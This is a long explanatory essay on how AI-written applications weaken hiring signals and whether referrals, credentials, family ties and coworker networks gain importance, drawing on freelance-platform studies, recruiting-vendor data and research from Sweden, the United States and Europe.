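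Suppose graduates have an average ability of 110 and other candidates 90, and one candidate from each group scores 120. If ρ, the weight the employer gives the score, is 0.5, the employer expects the graduate to have an ability of 115 and the non-graduate 105. If AI makes it harder to tell what a candidate can do and ρ falls to 0.2, the estimates become 112 and 96. The gap grows from 10 points to 16, although neither candidate has changed. Degrees then pay more, so more people get them, and employers ask for them in jobs that are no harder than before. Chen and Meng call this credential inflation. They expect requirements to jump suddenly when employers stop trying candidates out.

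Chen and Meng describe the prediction as untested, and a different paper now appears to be posted in place of their March 2026 draft. Their evidence predates generative AI. They cite Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn's finding that employers asked for higher credentials in routine occupations after the 2008 recession. They also cite Joseph Fuller and Manjari Raman, who documented firms dropping degree requirements where they could assess skills directly.

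Chen and Meng's explanation for the fall in ρ is also questionable. If AI added the same amount to everyone's work, an employer could subtract it and see the same differences as before. Reliability falls in their model because they measure how informative output is by comparing differences in ability with average output, which AI raises. A more convincing explanation is that some candidates use AI more than others, so an employer cannot tell how much of a good piece of work is the candidate's own.

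The formula is not limited to degrees. If employers group applicants by who recommends them instead of by credential, the same reasoning predicts that they will rely more on referrals. Chen and Meng's model does not include contacts, so it cannot show whether employers would choose credentials or referrals.

A degree or a referral is worth less to an employer who already has the other. When σ is $10,000 and applications are worthless, an honest referral adds $5,600. If a degree restores reliability to 0.17, the referral adds only $3,300, as it did before AI. If the degree restores reliability to 0.25, the referral adds $2,800, less than before AI. Even a fairly weak credential could therefore cancel the rise in the value of referrals.

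On Upwork, clients hiring for the work most exposed to AI gave credentials less weight after ChatGPT's release, which counts against Chen and Meng's prediction, at least for freelancers. The Kolkata experiment suggests that a degree would not replace everything a good referral offers, because able men knew something about their friends that a CV would not have shown. The advantage of the recruits these men chose for the 50-rupee bonus did not shrink when Beaman and Magruder controlled for age, education, occupation, income and scores on two cognitive tests.

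## Hiring when written applications no longer show ability

In the two-applicant example, when AI halved the differences between workers, an honest referral became more valuable only if applications also became much less informative. The best evidence on whether applications have become less informative comes from Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where clients hire people for short jobs. The company keeps every application, including unsuccessful ones, and records what clients and workers clicked.

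### Why a tailored letter carried information

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how a costly action can reveal ability even if the action is useless. Suppose a letter tailored to one vacancy raises an applicant's chance of getting the job by 5 percentage points, and the job is worth $1,000 more to the applicant than the alternative. The letter is then worth $50 to the applicant. A programmer who understands the job can write it in an hour, which takes $20 of their time. One who doesn't understand the job needs four hours, or $80 of their time, because they have to work out what the client is asking for. Only the first programmer gains by writing the letter, so the letter is evidence that its writer understands the job, even if its contents are dull.

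If AI can write the letter in a minute, both programmers send a good one, and the client can't tell from the letters which programmer is better.

### Proposals on Freelancer.com

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested whether applications had worked this way. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. Workers applied with a short written proposal and a bid, the price they asked for the whole job.

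A language model gave each proposal a total score from 0 to 18, based on nine questions such as whether the worker had read the details of the post and understood how complex the task was. The five questions about tailoring counted double, and a proposal copied almost word for word from another application scored zero on those five. Galdin and Silbert also measured effort as the time between a worker first opening the post and applying.

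Before the release of ChatGPT, proposals worked much as Spence's theory predicts. Workers spent only about a minute and a half on each, but the same worker's proposals scored higher when they spent longer. Among workers who won the job, those who had spent longer were more likely to finish it with a five-star rating. Clients could not see how long anyone had spent, but they were willing to pay more for workers with higher-scoring proposals. A score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $25.67, when the average bid was about $149.

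In jobs posted from late March 2024, the same improvement was worth only $14.85. This understates the change, because AI had spread out the scores and a standard deviation now covered more points. One point was worth about $9.20 before ChatGPT and about $3.30 afterwards. Proposals differed more than before, contrary to the World Economic Forum's account that they came to look alike, but clients could no longer learn much about a worker from the differences.

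Freelancer.com introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023. Proposals written with it averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT, and those that workers spent longer on scored lower. High scores no longer predicted a five-star rating. The time a worker spent on a proposal still did, but clients could no longer judge a worker's effort from the proposal.

### A market without proposals

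To estimate how this changes who gets the work, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT. Each worker knows their own ability and what the job would cost them, then chooses a bid and how much effort to put into the proposal. More able workers find that effort easier. Clients see the bid, the proposal and a few facts such as the worker's country and platform reputation, and choose whoever offers the best value.

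According to the fitted model, clients valued a worker at the 80th percentile of ability $97 more than one at the 20th. The correlation between proposal scores and ability was 0.55. Reputation, country and how early the worker applied together explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

Galdin and Silbert then removed proposals from the model, leaving clients with only the bid and those few facts. Clients hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to have higher costs, so they could not win by underbidding. Average wages fell by 5%. In terms of the wage equation, r_s fell.

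Clients, however, came out very slightly ahead, because the lower prices they paid made up for getting weaker workers. This counts against the argument that employers will go back to hiring people they know, since a client who loses nothing has no reason to look for a better source of information. A firm hiring for a permanent job probably would lose, because a bad hire there costs far more than a bad $150 website.

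The simulation is also an extreme case, since real clients still gave some weight to proposals in 2024. Galdin and Silbert inferred ability from workers' bids and from a minute or two of effort on each application rather than measuring it directly, so "ability" in the model may include things like enthusiasm for the particular job.

### What happened when the AI tool arrived

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of Freelancer.com's writing tool more closely. Only workers on certain paid plans could use it, so the other workers served as a comparison group. The data cover 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. They measured how well a letter was tailored to a job by how closely its distinctive words matched those in the job post.

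Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations. Workers who had written generic letters gained most, and a worker one standard deviation above average gained about half as much as the average worker. Before the launch, a letter that was one standard deviation better tailored was about 0.49 percentage points more likely to get a callback, meaning that the client started a private conversation. Afterwards the difference was about 0.24 points, a fall of 52%. The link between tailoring and job offers disappeared.

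The reward for tailoring fell by 70% for letters written with the AI tool and by 36% for letters workers wrote themselves, so clients seem to have spotted some of the AI letters but given less credit for tailoring in every letter. Clients who had hired on the platform in the months before the launch cut the weight they gave to tailoring by about half, compared with just over a quarter for clients who had not hired in those months.

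Hiring rates, wages and the share of jobs completed did not change. This fits Galdin and Silbert's finding that clients lose little, but Cui and colleagues followed the market for only about five months after the launch. They also could not measure how much better a different worker would have done a job, only whether it was completed.

### When AI makes applications more informative

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) show in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that AI can make applications more or less useful, depending on whether it helps experts or novices more. Suppose an expert's pitch would score 8 and a novice's 5. If AI adds 1 point to the expert's pitch and 3 to the novice's, the scores become 9 and 8, and a busy reader will often confuse the two. If AI adds 3 points to the expert's and 1 to the novice's, the gap grows from 3 points to 5.

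In one set of experiments, job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT. Employers and investors then judged the writers' expertise, which the researchers already knew from the writers' backgrounds. Access to ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4% to 9%. It also made them 6% to 9% more interested in costlier information, such as a background investigation. But among writers from countries where English is not the main language, ChatGPT helped experts more than novices, and evaluators became more accurate. Weak English had probably hidden what some of the experts knew. An engineer in Hanoi with no contacts abroad may be able to use AI as a partial substitute for someone to vouch for them.

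A loss of 4% to 9% is small compared with the fall in reliability required in the two-applicant example, from 0.5 to below 0.17. In the model Cowgill and colleagues use, the average squared error is proportional to one minus reliability, so a 9% increase in error would lower reliability from 0.5 to about 0.46. If skill differences stayed the same, a referral worth $3,300 would then be worth about $3,700. The loss today could be larger, because newer models may help novices more than the versions in these experiments did.

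*Labor market signals* (2026), from Tilburg University in the Netherlands, also suggests that recruiters are harder to fool than the Freelancer.com results imply. In two field experiments, AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but brought no more interview invitations, because the improvements were concentrated in standard passages that matter little to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed greater value on good letters that people had written themselves.

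### Reviews or price?

Clients who stop trusting letters can use other information, and on Freelancer.com they turned to reviews. Galdin and Silbert estimate that a reputation score one standard deviation higher was worth as much to clients as a bid $27.96 lower before ChatGPT and $46.24 lower in 2024. Cui and colleagues found that reputation counted for 22% more in callbacks, with no clear change in its effect on offers. Neither study found that clients had become more sensitive to price.

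Siddiq and Zhang found the reverse on Upwork, where reputation came to matter less and price more. The difference may come partly from which workers they compared. Their exposure scores treat most software development as barely exposed to AI, whereas both Freelancer.com studies look mainly at programmers. If clients hiring programmers began to rely more on reviews, a comparison that treats programmers as nearly unaffected would make reviews appear to matter less in hiring translators, even if translators' clients had not changed how they hire.

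The Freelancer.com studies also compared applicants for the same jobs, which is better evidence of how clients choose than Siddiq and Zhang's counts of contracts. But Freelancer.com lists applicants largely in order of reputation, and applications per job rose from 29 to 63 between Galdin and Silbert's two periods. Clients who read from the top and stop partway will hire more people with good reputations, even if they care no more about reviews than before. Galdin and Silbert tried to allow for this by keeping only the applications that each client had probably seen, but the order could still affect which of those applicants the client chose.

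This evidence doesn't show whether clients turned to people they knew, because more than 99.9% of the applications in Galdin and Silbert's data came from people who had never worked for that client. Reviews favour established workers over newcomers, much as contacts do. Workers who had never won a job on the platform sent 13% of applications before ChatGPT and 21% after it, so a larger share of applications relied on the letter alone just as letters lost their value.

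Most employers have no star ratings for applicants. The nearest equivalent is the opinion of someone who has worked with the applicant. Employers usually can't get that opinion about a stranger until late in the hiring process, but a referred candidate comes with it from the start.

### Tests and interviews

Employers can also collect better evidence themselves, and they seem to be doing so. Interviews per hire were 33% above their 2021 level, according to Gem's *Key takeaways from the 2026 Recruiting Benchmarks Report*. Gem sells recruiting software, and its customers were hiring about 30% fewer people than before the downturn that followed 2021, so some of the increase may just reflect employers having more freedom to be selective.

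Interviews take a lot of time. *The State of Startup Hiring* (Westmark, 2026) reports that startups with fewer than 25 employees receive about 300 applications from strangers for every person they hire. Its data come from customers of the software company Ashby. Interviewing each applicant for half an hour would take 150 hours, but these firms now spend about 21 hours on interviews for each technical hire. They have to choose which few applicants to interview, and cover letters and CVs used to help them do that.

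Take-home tests are one cheaper filter. Westmark (2026) found in *Recruiting Operations Benchmarks* that about 13% of hires across all of Ashby's customers completed one. In business roles, the share rises from about 9% where there are few applications to 23% where there are the most. In technical roles, it stays between 8% and 14%. Applicants can ask AI to do an unsupervised test, just as they can ask it to write a letter. Scott Bonneau, Shopify's head of recruiting, says in Ashby's *Talent Trends* that the company now gives candidates real business problems and watches how they use AI to solve them. It also looks for evidence that is harder to produce on demand, such as published code or research.

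AI can make interviewing cheap. In a field experiment that Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel reported in 2025, a recruitment firm randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants who spoke to the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, and 17% more of them were still in the job a month later. Of the applicants given a choice, 78% picked the AI.

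Interviewing every applicant may be the most serious alternative to referrals. If a firm can interview all 300 applicants, a friend inside the firm is less useful for getting noticed. The method suits customer service unusually well because the job involves talking to strangers. Applicants for other work could have AI feed them answers during a remote interview, and a firm that responds by requiring in-person interviews would again lack the time to meet everyone.

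### Why a referral's advantage can grow when nothing about referrals changes

The Job Insiders' *The Surprising Stat That Proves AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired* (2025), a piece of career advice, claims that the advantage of referrals over online applications has grown to twentyfold in less than ten years because employers trust strangers less and their own networks more. It compares 2016 figures from one recruiting-software company, Lever, with 2025 figures from Gem. In Lever's data, which Maurer (2016) reported in *Lever Study Shows 1 in 100 Candidates Is Hired*, employers hired 1 in 16 referred candidates and 1 in 152 direct applicants, a 9.5-fold advantage for referrals. Gem's report for 2026 puts the advantage at 11 times, which would be hardly any growth.

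Even a real increase would not show that employers rely more on referrals. The table presents a hypothetical firm that hires ten people a year, before applications from strangers triple and in three scenarios afterwards.

| | Strangers who apply | Strangers hired | Referred candidates | Referred candidates hired | Referral advantage | Referrals' share of hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 8 | 20 | 2 | 12.5 times | 20% |
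| Same people hired | 3,000 | 8 | 20 | 2 | 37.5 times | 20% |
| Firm relies less on referrals | 3,000 | 9 | 20 | 1 | 16.7 times | 10% |
| Firm relies more on referrals | 3,000 | 6 | 20 | 4 | 100 times | 40% |

In the second row, the firm hires the same people it would have hired before, but the referral advantage triples because 2,000 more people without referrals applied and were rejected. In the third row, the firm hires half as many referred candidates, and their advantage still grows. The share of hires that come through referrals is a much better guide to what employers are doing than the referral advantage.

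Ashby's real figures are similar to those in the table. Westmark (2025), in *Are referred candidates more likely to get hired?*, analysed 38 million applications from 2021 to 2024. Referrals fell from 2% of applications to under 1%, and offers to people who applied on their own fell from 7 per 1,000 applicants to 2 per 1,000. Over the whole period, 40% of referred candidates got an interview and 16% of those got an offer, or 64 offers per 1,000 referred candidates. If that rate had stayed constant, referred candidates would have gone from about 9 times as likely to get an offer as people who applied on their own to 32 times as likely. The true increase was smaller because offer rates fell for referred candidates too.

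AI did not cause all of the extra applications. Ashby's *Recruiter Productivity* (2026) shows that applications per hire tripled between 2021 and 2024, a period that began nearly two years before ChatGPT and included the end of a hiring boom. The number stayed above 300 throughout 2025.

### Who actually gets hired

Judging by the share of hires, which is the better measure, employers are not generally going back to referrals. Ashby found that referrals made up a falling share of its customers' hires in the years to 2024, while the share who applied on their own rose. More recently, referrals made up 18% of hires across companies of all sizes, and applicants with no introduction made up 53%. At startups, which might be expected to hire friends, referrals made up 15%.

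Other figures vary widely. Employ, another software company, counts only 7.5% of its customers' hires in 2025 as referrals. Juniper Square, one of Ashby's customers, gets more than 20% of its hires through referrals and says the share is rising, but its recruiters actively seek referrals by going through every new employee's LinkedIn contacts with them. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, reports that many companies hire most of their engineers through referrals and by approaching people directly.

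Sourcing, the industry's term for recruiters approaching candidates directly, differs from hiring through connections because the recruiter and candidate have usually never met. In Gem's data, sourced candidates make up 2.6% of applications but 11% of hires. Close to half of these hires, up from about a quarter in 2021, were already in the company's database, often because they had applied before. A firm that no longer trusts new application letters can go back to people it has already interviewed, which helps a runner-up from last year who has no friends there.

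All of these vendors have a commercial interest in their findings. Ashby offers software that sorts applications and flags fake candidates, which is worth more to a firm that feels swamped. Gem, which concludes that sourcing finds the best people, sells sourcing tools. Their customers also lean towards technology companies, and the software records a referral only if somebody enters one. An accountant who hears of a vacancy from a former flatmate and then applies through the website is not recorded as a referral. Ashby's share is less than half the 40% that Lester and colleagues found among American employees, so these databases probably miss much of the help that contacts give. They would also miss any rise in informal tips.

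Ashby's data show where a referral helps. Referred candidates pass the first screening conversation 52% of the time, compared with 35% for all candidates. They also pass the main interviews more often (36% to 24%) and do slightly better at the last two stages. Over the four stages combined, a referred candidate who reaches the first conversation is about 2.4 times as likely as others to get the job. Since the overall advantage is somewhere between 9 and 32 times, most of it must arise earlier, when someone decides which applications to pursue.

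Once hired, referred workers may be no better than the rest. Shopify compared the performance of employees who were referred, approached by recruiters or hired after applying on their own, and found no statistical difference. Burks and colleagues got similar results for everyday measures of output in call centres and trucking. These findings suggest that many applicants without connections who never got to speak with an employer would have done the job just as well.

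### The internet as a precedent

Online job boards made applying for work much easier a generation before ChatGPT did. The share of unemployed Americans who reported using contacts to look for work nearly tripled between 2000 and 2010, even though job boards also advertised vacancies to everyone, which should have made a tip from a friend less valuable.

That could mean that contacts became more important as online applications piled up, but the decade ended with the worst recession since the 1930s. People who have been out of work for months try everything, including asking relatives. Reported use also doesn't measure whether contacts led to jobs. If contacts had largely replaced other ways of finding work, their share of jobs should have risen well above the traditional estimate of half. Lester and colleagues found a share of only 40% for 2013 to 2018, although surveys that ask the question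 differently are hard to compare.

### Referral requests that AI writes

AI can also write requests for referrals. An applicant can have it find fifty employees of a firm, identify a university or former employer the applicant shares with each, and send them all friendly notes within hours. Many firms pay staff a bonus when someone they refer is hired, and passing on a CV takes a minute, so some employees will agree to refer people they have never met.

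This would weaken referrals in the same way AI weakened letters. In the invented firm, 2 of the 20 referred candidates (10%) got jobs. Suppose 40 strangers persuade employees to refer them, and they are no better than the other strangers, of whom the firm hires about 1 in 375. The success rate of referred candidates falls to about 3.5%, and recruiters who notice will stop treating a referral as a reason to read further.

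Firms can respond by asking how the employee knows the applicant. Juniper Square already separates referrals, whose work the employee has seen, from leads, whom the employee merely likes. Ashby's data suggest that this difference matters. In business roles, candidates referred by someone who does the same kind of work got the job 5.2% of the time, compared with 3.1% for those referred by other employees. If recruiters learn to discount casual introductions, applicants whose only tie to the firm is an acquaintance would lose out. A former colleague who has watched someone work for three years would be at least as useful as before.

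## Who gets the jobs when there are fewer of them

A former colleague's recommendation is valuable to a firm that can't tell which applicants are good. Connections could also become more valuable at firms that judge applicants well, if automation leaves fewer good jobs than qualified people. Normally pay would fall until some applicants looked elsewhere. If pay doesn't fall, employers have to choose among qualified applicants in some other way, which economists call rationing. They can ration jobs by exam results or degrees, or by hiring people their staff already know.

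Suppose 100 equally qualified people apply to a firm that pays $30 an hour, and each could earn $20 elsewhere. Twenty of them have a parent who works there, and the firm hires those 20 first. The table shows how their advantage changes as the number of jobs falls.

| Jobs | Chance with a parent inside | Chance without | Gap | Value of the parent, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100% | 87.5% | 12.5 points | $1.25 |
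| 60 | 100% | 50% | 50 points | $5.00 |
| 20 | 100% | 0% | 100 points | $10.00 |
| 10 | 50% | 0% | 50 points | $5.00 |

As the number of jobs falls from 90 to 20, the return to connections rises only because applicants without connections become less likely to get a job. Below 20 jobs, the return falls because some connected applicants don't get jobs either.

Union agreements and minimum wages can stop pay from falling, and some firms choose to pay above the going rate. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, suggest why a beginner may be unable to get a job by offering to work for less. Senior lawyers learned their trade by reviewing contracts, and software can now do much of that work. No single beginner can offer a pay cut large enough to change a firm's decision to automate. Afrouzi and colleagues also describe a theory by Ide in which beginners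 could in principle pay for their training by accepting low wages, but a wage floor and a lack of savings keep them from accepting low enough wages.

Entry-level jobs do not have to become scarce, however. In the model Afrouzi and colleagues use, the same technology also helps managers create new tasks, some of which beginners can learn from. If beginners learn enough on the job, cheaper technology can increase the work available to them.

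### Swedish school leavers in a slump

Sweden's recession in the early 1990s shows what happens to family hiring when jobs suddenly become scarce, although automation was not the cause. Youth unemployment rose from under 5% to more than 20% within a few years. *When Strong Ties are Strong* (Kramarz and Skans, 2013) followed everyone who finished school or university between 1988 and 1995, tracking each group for seven years. It examined each person's first stable job, defined as one that lasted at least four months of a year and paid in total at least what a janitor earned in three months of full-time work.

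About 10% found that job at a parent's workplace. The share was 14% among those with only compulsory schooling and 3.2% among university graduates. Including siblings, uncles and aunts raised the overall share to 14%, according to the researchers' summary on the economics website VoxEU.

Kramarz and Skans compared people who had left the same school in the same year after studying the same subject, because children might end up at a parent's workplace just by living nearby and training for the same trade. Only about 0.5% of them started work at the workplace of a given classmate's parent. Having their own parent at a workplace raised the chance of starting there by 6 percentage points on average, by 9 points for those with only compulsory schooling and by 1.8 points for university graduates. Parents also mattered more for people with low grades.

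Parents mattered more where unemployment was higher, as we would expect if jobs were rationed. For university graduates, though, unemployment made no clear difference to how much their parents helped. Parents with high pay and long service helped most, which suggests that firms judged children partly by how good their parents were as employees.

Having a parent at another site of the same firm also helped much less than having one in the same building, although a parent at another site could presumably hear about vacancies. Children were only about 1 point more likely than their classmates to join a workplace that a parent had already left, compared with 5 points for the parent's current workplace. The effect therefore comes less from job tips than from parents being able to vouch for their children or keep an eye on them.

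The Swedish data are a poor fit for the invented firm above, where every job that goes to an employee's child is one that someone else loses. When an employee's child finished school, workplaces with at most 15 staff hired more new graduates in total and no fewer of the others. Kramarz and Skans conclude that some of these jobs would not otherwise have existed or would not have gone to beginners.

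One reason may be that the family accepted less money. The children started on 8% less than other beginners at the same workplace but caught up within three years. Their parents' pay had been growing faster than their colleagues' pay, but it stopped doing so in the year the child arrived. The parents may have accepted smaller raises in exchange for the job, or they may have worked unusually hard beforehand to make a good impression. If they did accept smaller raises, the family partly paid for the job in a way that a school leaver with no parent there could not.

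The children also found work about half a year sooner than their classmates and were 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to have a job three years later.

### A parent's employer in the United States

Working for a parent's employer is common in North America too. Corak and Piraino report in *The Intergenerational Transmission of Employers* that about 40% of young Canadian men have worked for an employer that also employed their father. Staiger (2025) finds in *The Intergenerational Transmission of Employers and the Earnings of Young Workers* that 29% of Americans have worked for a parent's employer by age 30, and that 5% do so in their first stable job.

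To measure the effect of parents' connections, Staiger compared firms that a parent had recently joined with firms that a parent would join a few years later. Both should suit the child about equally well, but the parent would know people only at the firm they had already joined. Young people were five times as likely to start work there, which implies that about 80% of those who worked for a parent's employer did so because of the connection.

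Estimating how starting work at a parent's employer affects pay is harder, because young people with poor prospects are the most likely to turn to their parents. Siblings without a college degree were almost twice as likely to start at a parent's employer as their siblings with one. Those who started there earned only about 4% more than their siblings who did not, but this may understate the benefit, because they might have earned less than their siblings anywhere else. Staiger therefore compared young people whose parents worked for the same employer but who started looking for work at different times, some when it was hiring and others when it was not. The comparison also accounted for what was happening at other local firms in the same industry.

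Young people who got in because the firm was hiring earned 24% more in their first job than they would have earned elsewhere, and 20% more three years later. Most of the gain came from joining firms that pay everyone well. The typical beneficiary got a blue-collar job instead of a low-skilled service job. This is much better evidence that a connection can get a worker a job that pays a rent than the Swedish pay comparisons are.

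The same method shows that parents can help less when their own firm is hiring little. A child was 2.8 percentage points less likely to start at a parent's firm when it was among those hiring least than when it was among those hiring most, a large difference given that only 5% start there on average. In Sweden, parents mattered more when jobs were scarce everywhere, but in the United States they mattered less when jobs were scarce at their own firm. Automation that reduces hiring in a parent's line of work would therefore make parents less able to help their children find jobs just as more young people need that help.

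### When everyone asks for a referral

Scarcity also sends more people to the same contacts. Between 1998 and 2010, the share of unemployed Americans who asked friends and neighbours about jobs rose and fell closely with the unemployment rate, according to Schmutte (2015), in *Labor Markets with Endogenous Job Referral Networks*. Schmutte's model shows why all this asking may achieve little. The chance that a given contact provides a job is

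(1 − u) × λ × (1 − e^−s) ÷ s

u is the unemployment rate, which matters because only a contact with a job passes on an offer. λ is the chance that the contact has heard of a job, and s is the average number of people asking each contact. The last part of the formula is the chance of being chosen over the others who ask, which is 79% if s is 0.5 and 43% if s is 2.

In an invented example, unemployment is 5%, λ is 10%, and each unemployed person asks 10 people, so each contact receives 0.5 requests on average. An unemployed person then has a 53% chance of getting an offer through a contact. In a slump, unemployment doubles to 10% and λ halves. If each unemployed person still asks 10 people, the chance falls to 25%. If only one of them asks 20 people, that person's chance is 43%, but if they all ask 20, each has a 32% chance.

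Schmutte tested the crowding idea with a 2008 survey that asked Americans whether a friend or relative had referred them to their job. In states where more of the unemployed asked friends for help, workers who had recently changed jobs were less likely to have been referred. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share asking for help was associated with a drop of about 5 percentage points in the share referred, from an average of about 30%. But the test used only 152 workers, and it did not support the model's prediction that referrals would work less well where unemployment was higher. Employers might also become less willing to accept referrals when too many people seek them, which would produce the same pattern without competition for contacts.

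The share of jobs found through contacts seems not to have risen after 2000, although many more unemployed people reported using contacts. Crowding could explain this.

### Workers whose workplace closes

Experienced workers who lose a job can turn to former colleagues as well as family. *Learning through Coworker Referrals* (Glitz and Vejlin, 2019) cites research on Sweden in which former co-workers rank just behind immediate family as a route to a job. To measure how much former co-workers help, economists study workplaces that close, because everyone there has to look for work at the same time, whether or not they have useful contacts.

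Cingano and Rosolia (2012), in *People I Know*, compared Italian workers who lost their jobs in the same closure but had previously worked with different people. Workers found jobs sooner when a larger share of their former colleagues were employed. An increase of one standard deviation in that share shortened unemployment by about 8%. The paper's 2007 draft describes the region studied, in northern Italy, as a tight labour market, where employers struggle to fill jobs. The study therefore provides little evidence about places where most employers have stopped hiring.

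In Austria, a firm was about twice as likely to hire someone who had lost a job when their workplace closed if one of that person's former co-workers already worked there, according to *Coworkers, networks, and job-search outcomes among displaced workers* (Saygin, Weber and Weynandt, 2021). An earlier version, *Coworkers, Networks and Job Search Outcomes*, reports that 21% of the people who lost their jobs found work at a firm that already employed a former co-worker.

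In *Coworker Networks in the Labour Market*, Glitz (2013) studied what happens to job seekers when their contacts lose their jobs too, which is closest to what automation might do. Glitz looked at men who had lost their jobs when their workplaces closed in four large German metropolitan areas, and counted as contacts everyone they had worked with in the previous five years. Some of these contacts had since moved to other firms and lost their jobs there in mass layoffs. The job seekers had nothing to do with those layoffs, so any effect on their own prospects probably came through the contacts.

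When the share of a man's former colleagues who had jobs was 10 percentage points lower, he was 7.5 points less likely to have a job a year after the closure. The share had no clear effect on the pay of those who found jobs, and its effect on employment disappeared after the first year.

### When automation hits a whole occupation

A town's telephone exchange usually switched to dial all at once, so many of an operator's former colleagues lost their jobs when she did. If a similar change cut the employment rate of a worker's former colleagues from 80% to 60%, Glitz's estimate implies that the worker would be 15 percentage points less likely to have a job a year later. The real loss could be larger, because the estimate comes from German workers whose contacts lost their jobs in layoffs at particular firms, while other firms may still have wanted the same skills. Automation can eliminate those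 vacancies too.

This would not necessarily lower the return to connections, meaning the benefit a connection brings to someone who has one. When the accountant's former flatmate loses the finance job, the accountant has fewer useful connections, but a connection to someone who still has a job may be worth as much as before. A columnist who looks at the few people with such a connection might conclude that who you know matters more, even though most of the people who lost their jobs no longer know anyone who can help.

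How badly this affects a worker depends on where their useful contacts work. Gyetvai and Zhu (2022), in *Coworker Networks and the Role of Occupations in Job Finding*, found that workers in low-skilled jobs in Hungary got most help from former colleagues in exactly the same occupation, while workers in jobs that required at least a high-school education got it from former colleagues in other occupations. If robots replace warehouse pickers everywhere, a picker's best contacts lose their jobs too, whereas if software replaces only bookkeepers, a bookkeeper's contacts in sales or purchasing keep theirs. That advantage would disappear if AI reduced hiring in all kinds of office work at once.

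Findings from elsewhere differ on which contacts help most. In Italy, former colleagues helped more when their new employer used similar technology to the job-seeker's old one. In later work on Germany, Glitz found that colleagues who had moved to a different industry helped more. In the Italian study, contacts who had recently looked for a job themselves were also especially helpful. Some of the first people to lose their jobs to automation might therefore help others later, if they find work in occupations that are still hiring.

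### Entry-level jobs and AI

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that they had found no widespread displacement of workers in the United States, but that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Employment of older workers in the same occupations kept growing.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in government data and compared it with the aftermath of two earlier recessions. The table shows how employment changed in the 20% of industries most exposed to AI and in the rest. Younger workers are aged 22 to 24 and older workers 35 to 44.

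| Change in employment | 2000 to early 2004 | 2007 to early 2011 | 2022 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Younger, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Older, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Older, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Younger workers' relative loss in exposed industries | −15% | −18% | −16% |

The last row shows the difference between younger workers in exposed and other industries, minus the same difference for older workers. The recent loss is about the same size as the losses after 2000 and 2007, before generative AI existed, so these industries may simply be quick to stop hiring beginners in hard times. When Meng and Chen shuffled the exposure labels among industries in the same broad sector, they got a result at least as large as the recent one 12% of the time. Unlike in the earlier episodes, older workers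 in exposed industries have kept their jobs this time.

A separate household survey, which runs to September 2026 and classifies people by occupation, shows a relative employment loss of about 12% for 22- to 25-year-olds. Their employment barely changed in exposed occupations but grew by about 8% in others. Nearly all of this loss disappears if small groups of workers count as much as large ones. Meng and Chen also could not settle whether firms are hiring fewer young people or losing them faster, because the answer depends on how they treat people who start and leave a job within three months. The difference matters for connections because a parent can help a child get hired but may be less able to prevent a layoff.

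The studies from other countries that Meng and Chen cite disagree about how AI affects young workers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no decline in early careers in Denmark that they could tie to the adoption of AI. In France, employers hired fewer young people on permanent contracts into jobs exposed to AI, but also ended fewer of their contracts. In Sweden, laws that favour long-serving staff could explain why young workers lose out, whatever the role of AI. In the United States, junior hiring slowed at firms that adopted AI, but firms that adopted GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, hired more entry-level software engineers.

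Family connections may not matter more in exposed industries, even if the American pattern is real and parents there mostly still have jobs while fewer young people get in. Staiger's results suggest that a parent can help less when the parent's own firm is hiring less. The Swedish results suggest that parents' help increases with unemployment mainly for people without degrees, whereas many exposed jobs, such as programming, usually go to graduates. Staiger's data end in 2018 and the Swedish data in 2002, so neither study can show whether young people have relied more on their families since ChatGPT was released.

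Family connections might become more important if graduates who can't get jobs exposed to automation take work that people without degrees usually do, where parents are more help in getting hired. In Sweden, having a parent at a workplace raised the chance of starting there by 1.8 percentage points for university graduates and by about 7 points for people who had finished high school. If one graduate in ten moved into such work and relied on parents as much as the high-school group did, the average effect for graduates would rise from 1.8 to about 2.3 points.

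## Work in which the connection itself is what is paid for

In some occupations, the worker's connections are a large part of what the customer buys. This differs from a parent helping someone get hired, where the employer still pays for that person's work. Companies and interest groups pay lobbyists to influence legislation, and a lobbyist might earn the fee by understanding drug patents or by knowing the senator who is rewriting the law on them. American lobbying firms have to report their clients, fees and lobbyists to the Senate, so economists can compare the return to connections with the return to expertise.

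### When a lobbyist's senator leaves office

Former federal employees bring in more than half of American lobbying firms' revenue. Clients may be paying for their connections to people in office, or for their ability and knowledge of how laws get made. To separate these explanations, *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) examines what happened to former congressional aides working as lobbyists when the politician they used to work for left Congress. The aides lost a connection but kept their ability and experience.

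Using six-monthly reports from 1998 to 2008, they estimated:

log revenue = α + β × P + θ × experience + γ

Here α is the lobbyist's usual revenue, which captures talent and anything else that does not change. P is the number of the lobbyist's former bosses still in Congress. γ captures changes over time that affect everyone with ties to the same party and chamber, such as the party losing its majority. β therefore compares aides whose senator left with aides whose senator, from the same party, stayed.

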